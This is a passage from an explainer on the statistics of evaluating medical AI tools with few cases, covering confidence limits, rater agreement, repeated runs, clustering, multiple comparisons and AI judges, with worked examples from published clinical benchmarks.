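A tool that endangers 1 patient in 100 would therefore pass the 50-case test more often than not. To exclude a rate above 1%, the hospital would need 299 cases without a severe error (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). To exclude a rate above 0.1%, it would need 2,995. With exactly one severe error, it would need about 473 cases in total to exclude a rate above 1%.

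A tool that made severe errors in 2.9% of cases, the rate of the best system in NOHARM, would still have a 23% chance of making none in 50 similar cases.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. In the hospital's case, how thorough the search is depends on the raters. If they recognize only half of the severe errors, finding none puts an upper limit of 5.8% on the rate of recognized errors, so the true rate could be as high as 11.6%. Ruling out a true rate above 1% would then take 598 cases instead of 299.

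The rule also applies within subgroups, but the upper limit is much higher because there are fewer cases. If 10 of the 50 patients were over 80 and the tool made no severe errors for them, its error rate in that age group could be as high as 25.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies, following regulatory guidance, use the rule to assign a frequency to a reaction that never occurred in their trials, which can make the reaction look more common than it is. For the same reason, a hospital should write "no severe errors in 50 cases, upper limit 5.8%" rather than "severe error rate up to 5.8%".

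### How uncertain kappa is

The agreement between physicians A and B is even less certain than the pass rate. A simple large-sample formula for the standard error of kappa is

standard error = √(Po(1 − Po)/n) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is observed agreement and Pe is chance agreement. For the hospital, the top of the fraction is √(0.90 × 0.10/50) = 0.042. Dividing by 1 − 0.804 = 0.196 makes it about five times as large, or 0.216. The 95% interval is 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.216, which runs from 0.07 to 0.91. The slightly narrower range of 0.11 to 0.87 given earlier comes from a more complete formula by Fleiss and colleagues, which allows for the fact that chance agreement is also an estimate. Such wide ranges are no surprise when one changed verdict, with A accepting an output that both physicians had rejected, is enough to lower kappa to 0.34.

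Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an invented example in which five obstetricians judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rates. Two of them agree on 17 of the 20, with a kappa of 0.69 (interval 0.38 to 1.00). For all five, kappa is 0.45 (interval 0.22 to 0.67). Vanbelle and colleagues warn that the formulas used here become unreliable with two raters and fewer than 30 patients, or with agreement above about 0.90. The hospital's agreement is close to that 0.90 limit.

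They also warn that many statistical packages calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were 0, which usually makes the interval too narrow. For the hospital, that calculation would give an interval of 0.21 to 0.77.

Researchers can calculate how many cases they need for a confidence interval of a given width. According to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, they must specify the expected kappa, the confidence level, the precision and the expected share of positive verdicts. In its example, with an expected kappa of 0.70 and equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts, estimating kappa to within 0.05 takes 784 cases. If 90% of the verdicts were positive, the simple formula would give about 2,400.

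A small study can realistically aim for a wider margin if its verdicts vary enough. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* compared a commercial tool's readings of dental scans with a reference. For a margin of 0.20 either way, it needed 56 cases for one measurement, where chance agreement was 35%, and 42 for another, where it was 24%. With chance agreement of 80%, the hospital would need 225 cases for the same margin and 900 for a margin of 0.10. Sample size is harder to plan when several raters use a scale with several ordered categories, because there is usually no formula for it. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* instead simulates many studies of each size and counts how often the interval is narrow enough.

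### Comparing two tools on the same cases

Suppose the hospital tries a second tool on the same 50 cases, and the physicians accept 40 of its outputs. The first tool leads by 5 cases, or 10 percentage points.

| | Second tool acceptable | Second tool unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **First tool acceptable** | 37 | 8 |
| **First tool unacceptable** | 3 | 2 |

Both tools succeeded on 37 cases and both failed on 2. Those 39 cases do not help to show which tool is better. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, therefore uses only the other 11. If the tools were equally good, each of those 11 cases would be as likely to favor one tool as the other, like a coin flip. The chance of at least 8 heads in 11 flips is

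(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 = 0.113

Doubling this to allow for an equally large lead by the second tool gives an exact p-value of 0.23, meaning that two equally good tools would produce a split at least this uneven in 23% of comparisons with 11 such cases. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

The exact test is somewhat too cautious with so few cases. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.15 here. For the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds 1 to each of the two counts of cases where the tools differ and 2 to the total number of cases, then applies the usual large-sample formula. For the hospital, the interval runs from 4 points in the second tool's favor to 23 points in the first's, so the study has not shown that the tools are equally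 good either.

Researchers disagree about the best interval for paired results. Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian methods they tested did badly in small paired studies, and recommended a Bayesian method that accounts for the same questions being hard for both tools. In Arawjo's later simulations, Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage than that method and ran much faster. Arawjo and Bowyer's team both advise against bootstrap intervals. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no results, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 cases.

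Using the same cases for both tools helps most when they find the same cases difficult. If the second tool had failed on all 5 cases that the first failed, plus 5 more, the split would have been 5 to 0 and the p-value 0.06. If the tools had never failed on the same case, the split would have been 10 to 5 and the p-value 0.30. The totals would have been 45 and 40 either way. Readers who see only the totals cannot run the test, so evaluators should publish the result for each case.

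### Power, and two different safety questions

Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the true rates match the hospital's counts, so that the first tool alone succeeds on 16% of all cases and the second alone on 6%. A new 50-case comparison would then reach p < 0.05 with the exact test only about 22% of the time.

The usual large-sample formula for 80% power is

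n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

where d is the share of cases on which the tools differ (0.22) and g is the gap between them (0.10). It gives about 170 cases, and the exact test needs slightly more.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. The smallest split with an exact p-value below 0.05 is 6 to 0, which is a gap of 12 points in a 50-case study. If the real gap is 10 points, every statistically significant result will overstate it. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate how much better the winning tools are.

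Comparing two tools takes far more data when the outcome is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the sample sizes needed for red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output. Detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test. Excluding a rate above 1% for a single model takes only 299 prompts, if none produces a harmful response.

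The same set of prompts can therefore be large enough to put an upper limit on a harm rate but too small to detect a change in it. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough to exclude a 1% harm rate if no response is harmful, but it has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A vendor that tested an old and a new version on 520 prompts each could reasonably report an upper limit for the new version, but would have little basis for saying that the update had made no difference.

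Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. How much a clean result shows depends on which harm rates are being compared. A run of 50 cases without a severe error is about 15 times as likely from a tool with a 5% severe error rate as from one with a 10% rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at a 0.5% rate as at 1%. The hospital's 50 cases are therefore useful for ruling out frequent harm but nearly useless for ruling out rare harm.

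These calculations use harm rates that Kaur assumed, and they treat the prompts as independent. Similar prompts provide less information, so the number needed is often higher than calculated.

### What a small study does well

A study of 50 cases is useful for finding common kinds of failure. If the tool fails to adjust doses for poor kidney function in 5% of cases, the chance that at least one such failure appears is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. For a failure that affects 10% of cases, 20 cases give an 88% chance. But if a failure affects 1% of cases, the chance that it appears in 50 cases is only 39%. The physicians also have to notice the failure when it appears.

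One severe error can also be informative, although it is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the tool recommends a fatal dose and the hospital can reproduce the result, the hospital knows that this failure is possible and can look for the cause, whereas no number of clean cases can prove that the failure is impossible.

A small study is also a quick way to test a rubric. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the steady 1.69-point gap between the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists would have been obvious after 20 responses. A hospital that finds such a gap can rewrite the criterion before its physicians spend weeks on the full set.

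A small study can show that a tool is very bad. If the physicians had accepted only 30 of the 50 outputs, the Wilson interval would have been 46% to 72%, and a hospital that required 90% would not need more cases. It might even be able to stop after ten cases if four or more failed, because a tool with a true pass rate of 90% has only a 1.3% chance of failing that many. The hospital should write down this rule in advance, because checking after every case and stopping at the first bad run would reject too many good tools.

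### More cases or more raters

Physicians' time limits most evaluations. If the hospital's physicians have time for 100 readings in total, two can read the same 50 outputs, one can read 100, or five can read 20 each.

The hospital's own results give a rough idea of which is best. A and B together accepted 89% of outputs, so the variance of a single verdict is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098. They disagreed on 10% of outputs, and half of that, 0.05, is the variance due to disagreement about the same output. The other 0.048 comes from differences between outputs. With n cases and m readings of each,

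variance of the average acceptance rate = (0.048 + 0.05/m) / n

A second reading of the same output reduces only the 0.05, whereas a new case reduces both parts. One reading per case therefore gives the most precise average, as long as physicians are equally lenient. They usually aren't. Among the HealthBench physicians, leniency varied with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, and one physician's leniency affects every case that physician reads. The last column below assumes the same spread at the hospital:

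| How the hospital uses 100 readings | Cases | Standard error, equal leniency | Standard error, varying leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician reads every case | 100 | 3.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Two physicians read the same cases | 50 | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Five physicians read the same cases | 20 | 5.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Five physicians read different cases | 100 | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |

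Spreading different cases over several physicians is the best of these designs for estimating the average. It may also find a larger number of severe errors. If 2% of outputs contain a severe error and each physician independently notices half of these errors, 100 cases read once will reveal one on average, while 50 cases read twice will reveal 0.75.

But each verdict then depends on one physician, so the hospital could not calculate kappa, adjudicate disputes or tell a strict physician from one who happened to get worse outputs. A compromise is to give all five physicians the same 10 cases, plus 10 each that no one else reads. That still takes 100 readings, covers 60 different cases and would reveal large differences in strictness.

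Published results differ on whether to label more items or collect more ratings per item, partly because researchers want to measure different things. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a finding by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones, under particular assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits, from 9 to 20 on one set of toxicity ratings. Few hospitals could find 20 physicians for each case, but the finding supports using more than one or two raters.

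*AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for testing whether an AI judge can replace a human one. In its experiments, with three human ratings per item, models that passed the test with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. Scores needed more items to stabilize on tasks where people often disagreed.

To measure agreement itself, a study needs at least two raters for every case, but adding many more increases the total number of readings. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many recordings they would need to estimate an agreement of 80% with an interval no more than 10 points wide. With three obstetricians they would need 144 recordings and 432 readings in total, while with eight they would need 95 recordings but 760 readings.

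But the smaller total is not always feasible. Because each recording takes five minutes to read, Vanbelle and colleagues would ask each obstetrician to read at most 120, which rules out the three-person design. They choose six obstetricians and 120 recordings, for 720 readings. A hospital should therefore consider how many hours each physician can spare, as well as the total hours available.

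## Repeated runs and shared cases

The hospital could also collect more outputs without adding patients, by running each of its 50 cases three times. Suppose the physicians accept 135 of the 150 outputs, which is again 90%. If these were 150 separate cases, the Wilson interval would narrow from 79%–96% to 84%–94%. But a tool that handles a case well on one run will usually handle it well on the next two, so the extra 100 outputs add little information about how it would handle other patients.

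### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which this overlap inflates the variance of an average. With m runs of each case and a correlation of ρ between results from the same case,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated cases that would give an equally precise average. With three runs and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the 150 outputs are equivalent to about 58 unrelated cases. The interval becomes 80% to 95%, only slightly narrower than the one from 50 single runs.

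The formula comes from the same split as the Spearman-Brown formula, with runs in place of raters. If σ² is the variance of a single result, averaging m runs shrinks only the run-to-run part, (1 − ρ)σ², so the variance of a case's average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With unrelated results it would be σ²/m, and the design effect is the ratio of the two.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the hospital can estimate the correlation between runs of the same case by counting how often two of them get different verdicts. When 90% of outputs are acceptable, outputs from two different cases get different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If two runs of the same case differ only 3.6% of the time, the correlation is 1 − 3.6/18 = 0.8. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated the same way, but with raters instead of runs.

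| Correlation within a case | Effective cases, 3 runs of 50 | 10 runs of 50 | Unlimited runs of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 500 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 75 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 58 | 61 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a correlation of 0.8, a million runs of the 50 cases would be worth less than 13 new patients.

### The same cases or other cases

The hospital's score would move a little if it ran the same 50 cases again, and more if it drew 50 different ones. For n cases with m runs each, the variance of the score has a part for each kind of change:

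variance = ρσ²/n + (1 − ρ)σ²/(nm)

The right-hand part measures how much the tool varies on these cases. In the example, it gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the score on these 50 cases is 90%, plus or minus 2 points. Both parts together give a standard error of about 4 points, so the margin for cases like these in general is about 8 points. Extra runs shrink the 2-point margin toward zero but cannot reduce the 8-point margin below about 7.

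The narrow margin, which reflects only run-to-run variation, is enough for some claims. A hospital can use it to check whether a vendor's model update has made the answers to a fixed list of 50 safety checks worse, or to support a claim that one particular case gets a dangerous answer in about one run in ten. But "acceptable for about 90% of our patients" is a claim about people the hospital has not tested, so it needs the wide margin. A claim that one tool is better than another for such patients also depends on variation between cases, in this instance how much the gap between the tools varies from case to case.

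### NOHARM's two intervals

In an early version of NOHARM, a benchmark of potential harm from AI advice, Wu and colleagues reported severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, with a 95% interval of 21.6% to 22.8%. They ran ten trials with each of two prompts on the same 100 cases, and they describe their intervals as being around the means of independent trials. Such an interval covers only how much the model's results vary between trials on those 100 cases. Running 100 trials instead of 20 would have made it less than half as wide without testing the model on any new cases.

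The 100 cases can also be treated as a sample. If all 20 trials gave the same result for each case, they would provide no more information than one trial, and the Wilson interval for 22.2% of 100 cases would be about 15% to 31%. This range is our calculation, not Wu and colleagues'. It is the widest that clustering by case can justify, because any real variation between runs would narrow it.

Repeating the trials on the same 100 cases would probably not narrow the uncertainty in the model's rate much. If the published interval summarizes all 20 trials, the rate had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from one trial to the next. If the outcome had not depended on the case, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The ratio of the variances is roughly 0.1, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between outputs for the same case. The 2,000 outputs would then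 provide about as much information as single outputs from 110 cases.

The narrow interval is valid for a claim about the benchmark itself, such as "on these 100 cases, this model averages 22%". It is misleading as the precision of a harm rate for specialist consultations, or as a basis for ranking models. Suppose two models differ by 2 points, each with a margin of 0.6 points. If they had different outcomes on 10 of the 100 cases, the standard error of the gap across cases would be about 3 points, so another 100 consultations could easily reverse the order despite the narrow margins.

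In the later version, Wu and colleagues resampled whole cases. They also added ten altered versions of each case, expanding the benchmark from 100 consultations to 1,100 tasks. For each case, specialists reviewed 20 changes generated by a language model, such as an extra item of medical history, and picked ten that would change how the case read without changing the right advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions. Rerunning the original text could not have exposed that weakness, so the alterations are a useful test of robustness.

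Testing several versions of the same case adds little precision. Wu and colleagues report a within-case correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions per case, this gives a design effect of 6 to 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks provide as much information as roughly 116 to 183 unrelated cases.

### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster is a group of results that resemble each other because they share a case, a rater or a model. Wu and colleagues' method, the cluster bootstrap, keeps each cluster together. For the hospital's 50 cases with three runs each, it would work like this:

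1. Put the three results from each case in one envelope, making 50 envelopes.
2. Draw 50 envelopes at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some cases come up twice or more, and about a third do not come up at all.
3. Calculate the share of acceptable outputs among the 150 results drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times (Wu and colleagues used 10,000) and report the middle 95% of the shares.

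An ordinary bootstrap would instead draw 150 individual results. Nearly every case would then appear in every resample, so the confidence interval would be too narrow. To compare two tools, evaluators keep both tools' results for each case together and calculate the difference between the tools in each resample.

Wu and colleagues drew cases separately within each of the ten specialties, so every draw had ten cases per specialty. This matches how they built the benchmark. Because the specialties were fixed, the interval does not apply to others, such as psychiatry or surgery.

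Resampling cases assumes that the cases in the test set represent all the cases the evaluators could have drawn. This is reasonable with 100 cases. With ten, the resampled averages vary about 5% too little even in theory, and one unusual case can dominate the result. If no case contains a failure, no resample can contain one either, so the interval for the success rate runs from 100% to 100%, however few cases there are. In that situation, it is better to use the rule of three, applied to the number of cases.

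### Nine hundred answers to 50 questions

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer. They asked six AI systems each question three times, and three surgeons scored all 900 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Before starting, they had calculated that they needed 108 observations per system, and they counted 150 (50 questions × 3 runs). They acknowledge that the calculation assumed independent observations.

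Answers from repeated runs were far from independent, because the question alone accounted for 71% of the variance in accuracy. With a correlation of at least 0.71 between runs, the design effect is at least 2.4, so each system's 150 answers provide no more information than 62 independent answers. By that count, the study fell well short of its own target.

Its main comparison survives anyway. Vollmer and colleagues refitted their data with a mixed model, a regression that gives each shared source of variation its own term:

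score = system's average + question's easiness + system's quirk on that question + remainder

Fitting the model involves three steps:

1. The analyst decides which results share something. Here, all 18 answers to a question share its difficulty, and the three runs of one system on that question also share whatever that system happens to know about it.
2. The model treats the 50 easiness values as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. It does the same for the quirks and the remainder.
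3. It estimates the gaps between systems, with a margin of error that depends on those widths.

The system with access to the guideline beat the average of the other five by 0.97 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.14. From the published averages and standard deviations, we calculate that treating all 900 answers as unrelated would have given an interval of about 0.76 to 1.18. Accounting for the shared questions made the interval slightly narrower because all six systems answered the same ones, so a hard question lowered every score and canceled out when the systems were compared. Although ignoring clusters makes a single system's average look too precise, it can make a comparison on shared cases look less precise than it is.

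A mixed model accounts only for the sources of variation that the analyst includes. In a follow-up, Vollmer and colleagues gave five language models the questions with and without the guideline, and had another language model score the answers. Access to the guideline raised accuracy by 0.64 points (interval 0.47 to 0.80) on the original questions and by 1.11 points (interval 0.92 to 1.30) on 25 new questions about the same guideline. The intervals do not overlap. One likely reason is that the mixed model included differences in difficulty between questions but not differences in how much the guideline helped. If the guideline helps a lot with some questions and not at all with others, the uncertainty about new questions is larger than the intervals show. The new questions may also have been a different mix, since the team picked them from the guideline's recommendations.

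Having few raters is an even harder problem. To allow for differences in strictness, the model has to estimate from only three surgeons how much surgeons in general vary. Even if strictness follows a bell curve, the true spread could be anywhere from about half to six times the spread among the three. With 50 questions, the corresponding range is 0.84 to 1.25 times the observed spread. No software can reliably predict from three surgeons how a fourth would score. Vollmer and colleagues averaged the three surgeons' scores before fitting their main model, so its interval accounts for variation between questions but not between surgeons. They also fitted a model with a term for each surgeon, which led to the same conclusion.

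Neither method can remove a bias that all the raters share. When Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations and had the surgeons score the answers again, the surgeons could still tell with 98.5% accuracy which answers came from a system with the guideline. If they expected those answers to be better, their expectation contributed to the 0.97-point gap, and the interval around the gap does not account for that.

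### Thirty assessments of ten cases

Clustering is a bigger problem when there are few cases. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports on patients with rare diseases. To check an automated scoring system against clinicians, the study had five clinicians assess six cases each. The 30 assessments covered only ten cases, each seen by three clinicians.

The automated score for how well the reports avoided omissions was within two points of the clinician's, on a ten-point scale, in 26 of the 30 assessments (87%). If the 30 results are treated as independent, the Wilson interval is 70% to 95%. If the three assessments of each case always came out the same way, there would effectively be only ten results, and the interval would be 56% to 97%. The width of the correct interval is probably between these two.

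The clinicians and the automated system both passed the report on the check for invented facts in all 30 assessments. The one-sided upper limit for the disagreement rate is 9.5% if the 30 results are unrelated, but 25.9% if they amount to only ten unrelated results. Because nobody found an invented fact, the check could not show whether the automated system would recognize one.

The data are also clustered by clinician, since each clinician supplied a fifth of them. Chu and colleagues state that they did not model the repeated cases and clinicians, and they present their kappas of 0.69 to 0.76 as descriptive figures, without intervals adjusted for clustering. That is fair for such a small check, because with ten cases and five clinicians, an interval from a cluster bootstrap or mixed model would have been unreliable.

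### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it advised people to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues report 960 responses, which they built up as follows:

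- They wrote 30 scenarios, each in a version with only symptoms and history and a version that added vital signs, examination findings and test results. That made 60 vignettes.
- They presented each vignette in 16 variants. The patient was Black or white and a man or a woman, relatives or friends did or did not play down the symptoms, and there was or was not an obstacle to getting care.
- Every variant went into a new conversation, and the service had to write a short explanation and choose one of four levels: stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room.

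Three physicians set the correct level from published guidelines, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. They accepted one level for half the scenarios and two neighboring levels for the other half.

Among scenarios with one right answer, the service did best at the middle levels of urgency. It was right in 93% of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and in 77% when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35% of responses when the patient could stay home and in 48% of responses to emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor in a day or two. NDTV reported that the service "under-triaged more than half of simulated emergency medical cases".

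That figure is 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 responses came from two scenarios:

| Scenario | Emergency responses under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood) | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, added during peer review | 0 of 128 |

If the 64 results were unrelated, the interval around 52% would be 40% to 63%. A cluster bootstrap on the two scenarios can only draw asthma twice, ketoacidosis twice or one of each. Its interval of 16% to 88% therefore just runs from one scenario's result to the other's. The average over all six emergencies is 17%, but this is no better as an estimate for emergencies in general, because Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the four extra ones for being textbook presentations. The study does establish that the service repeatedly sent a patient with a dangerous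 asthma attack away from the emergency room, which is a serious finding even without a percentage.

In the reviews published with the paper, one referee objected that only 4 of the 30 vignettes with a single right answer were emergencies. After the revision, the same referee wrote that the service "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its output. Referees also questioned whether patients would write such orderly messages, whether making the service pick one level reflected normal use, and whether people in a real emergency would consult a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance.

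Ramaswamy and colleagues replied to the first round by adding the four textbook emergencies and presenting the study as a stress test. They conceded that the small emergency sample limits precision, but argued that the failures were unambiguous and that some people will use the service in emergencies whatever its purpose. They kept the forced choice because it makes scoring reproducible, and listed it as a limitation. They suggested that real performance is unlikely to be better, since the vignettes were complete and well organized. This is plausible but untested. In open conversation, the service could ask a question before giving advice, but the prompt required it to choose a level from the information it had. The scoring counted only the level, not the explanation. In at least one ketoacidosis response scored as under-triage, the service told the patient in its explanation to seek emergency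 care sooner if vomiting persisted.

The 16 variants were, however, well suited to testing whether irrelevant details change the advice. Comparing variants of the same scenario cancels out its difficulty. In scenarios with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when relatives or friends played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when they did not. The odds ratio was 11.7, with an interval of 3.7 to 36.6, so the referee's point about the variations does not always hold. For race, the odds ratio for under-triage was 1.96, with an interval of 0.51 to 7.53. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly note that this does not show equal treatment.

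A banner offering a suicide crisis line shows why a study needs separate cases as well as variants of each case. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the obvious explanation was that laboratory values suppress the banner. A referee asked for more vignettes, and the pattern did not hold across seven scenarios. In another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 variants with test results and in 7 of the 16 without. Ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. The small p-value was sound evidence about the first scenario, but the other scenarios showed that the explanation was wrong.

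A mixed model also changed the result for the service's stated confidence, which averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. The gap was statistically significant when the analysis ignored clustering, but not after Ramaswamy and colleagues gave each vignette its own term (p = 0.47). They conclude that the stated confidence is not informative. Strictly, their model tests whether more confident answers to the *same* vignette are more often right, whereas a patient would want to know whether confident answers are more reliable across different problems. A three-point gap would be of little use for either purpose.

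### Testing many things and reporting the best

If an evaluator runs 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Comparing every pair of systems would take 15 comparisons for the six systems in Vollmer and colleagues' paper and 276 for the 24 in Wu and colleagues' main analysis.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so Vollmer and colleagues required p < 0.0033 for each of their 15 pairs. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the one before it to match. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to their eight planned tests. The p-value for the effect of relatives' reassurance in scenarios with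 two acceptable answers stayed below 0.001. The next smallest, 0.109, became 0.76.

With hundreds of comparisons, these methods can miss most real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the differences the evaluator declares significant. At a 5% limit, about 2 of 40 such differences would be false on average. Wu and colleagues used this method and Holm's. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix p-values that are too small because the evaluator counted repeated runs as separate cases.

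Picking the tool with the highest score exaggerates its performance, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose the hospital tests ten tools on 50 cases, and each tool has a true pass rate of 90%. If their failures are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 48 out of 50, or 96%, on average. The same exaggeration occurs when a vendor tries ten prompts on one model and reports the best result.

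The effect of such a selection on a finding's credibility depends on which side it favors. Wu and colleagues compared four specialized clinical tools with four general models, choosing the highest-scoring model from each of three companies and the highest-scoring open model. This gave the general models a small unfair advantage, and the clinical tools still did better, which makes the finding more credible.

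Subgroup results have the same problem and rest on even less data. The ChatGPT Health study reports an under-triage rate of 87.5% for lung medicine, but all 32 responses come from the one asthma scenario. According to its notes, most specialties have too few vignettes for comparison. Vollmer and colleagues had only two to four questions for each of 17 topics and present the results by topic as ideas for further study.

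The hospital can protect itself by naming one main comparison before it starts and listing everything else it tried. If it still wants to choose among ten tools by score, it should run the top scorer on 50 new cases and quote only its score on those.

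## Using AI models as judges in place of physicians

Testing ten tools on 50 cases and retesting the best one on 50 new cases would give the hospital 550 outputs to score, which means 1,100 readings if physicians A and B both score each one. Benchmarks are much larger. *ClinConsensus* tested 11 models on 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, which makes 825,000 decisions. At one minute per decision, one physician would need about seven years of full-time work to make them all.

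Many evaluators use an AI judge instead of physicians. Wu and colleagues, who tested 45 language models on NOHARM, say that manual review cannot keep pace with the release of new models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

### From an output to a verdict

In *ClinConsensus*, the judge receives the case, a model's response and one criterion. It returns a short explanation and "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them, but it doesn't have to include every example listed after "such as". A program repeats this for all 30 criteria and counts the ones the response met. If the program cannot read the judge's reply, it counts the criterion as not met.

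NOHARM's grader takes more steps, because one answer can contain many recommendations:

1. A language model lists the separate clinical actions in the answer.
2. It compares them with the case's list of options and marks each option as fully, partly or not addressed.
3. A second model reviews the matches and corrects mistakes.
4. A program combines the matches with the physicians' earlier ratings of each option to find errors and their severity.

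For example, if the list specifies an antibiotic for five days and the answer recommends it for ten, the option is partly addressed and earns half credit. The physicians have already decided how harmful each mistake would be, so the grader only identifies what the answer recommends. This is easier than judging whether advice is safe, so good results do not show that a model could replace the physicians who wrote the ratings.

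### Testing the judge against physicians

Evaluators usually check an AI judge by having physicians score a sample of the same outputs. If the judge agrees with the physicians about as well as the physicians agree with each other, the evaluators use it to score the rest.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on 40 real consultations. GPT-4.1 drafted a reply to each consultation, and three internists and several AI judges decided whether the draft agreed with the specialist's actual reply. Several of the researchers also worked on NOHARM. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge for PhysAssistBench, which tests models in simulated work with a doctor, a patient and an electronic record.

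Some studies report macro-F1 instead of kappa. For yes-or-no criteria, macro-F1 is the average of agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met". Physicians A and B had 94% agreement on "acceptable" and 55% on "unacceptable", so their macro-F1 is 0.74.

| Study | Judge against human raters | Human raters against each other | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, NOHARM | Weighted kappa 0.804 | 0.784 | 1,410 labels |
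| Wu and colleagues, consultations | Kappa 0.75 (0.47 to 0.90) | 0.34 to 0.59 | 40 cases |
| Philipp and colleagues, German questions | Kappa 0.694 (0.619 to 0.754) | 0.709 | 200 questions |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench | Macro-F1 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | 29,511 items |
| *ClinConsensus* | Macro-F1 0.759 | 0.772 | 82,500 decisions |
| Du and colleagues, PhysAssistBench | 95.37% agreement | None given | 3,864 items |

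Physician agreement, the benchmark for an AI judge, depends on how researchers calculate it. In the consultation study, Wu and colleagues compared the best AI judge's 0.75 with physician kappas of 0.69 to 0.90. But those kappas compare each physician with a majority vote that includes the physician's own vote. Three people answering by coin flip would each match their majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others give the opposite answer. Each would have a kappa of 0.5 even though their answers were random.

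A fairer comparison uses pairs of individual raters. The best judge had kappas of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.55 with the three physicians, an average of 0.60. The physicians averaged 0.50 with each other, which still supports the conclusion that the judge was comparable to a physician. The small sample is a bigger problem. The physicians' majority vote rated 20 drafts concordant and 20 discordant, so a kappa of 0.75 means that the judge agreed with the majority on 35 of 40. That kappa is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of several judges tried on the same 40 cases.

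Philipp and colleagues compared each of their ten physicians with the majority of the other nine, so that no physician's own rating counted towards the majority. This gave an average kappa of 0.709. The average between pairs of physicians was only 0.612, because a single colleague is less consistent than a panel. GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa with the full panel was 0.616, well below 0.709, but it would have looked equal to a physician if the researchers had used the pairwise average as the standard. Only Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine AI raters, came close to 0.709.

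### A low standard and shared mistakes

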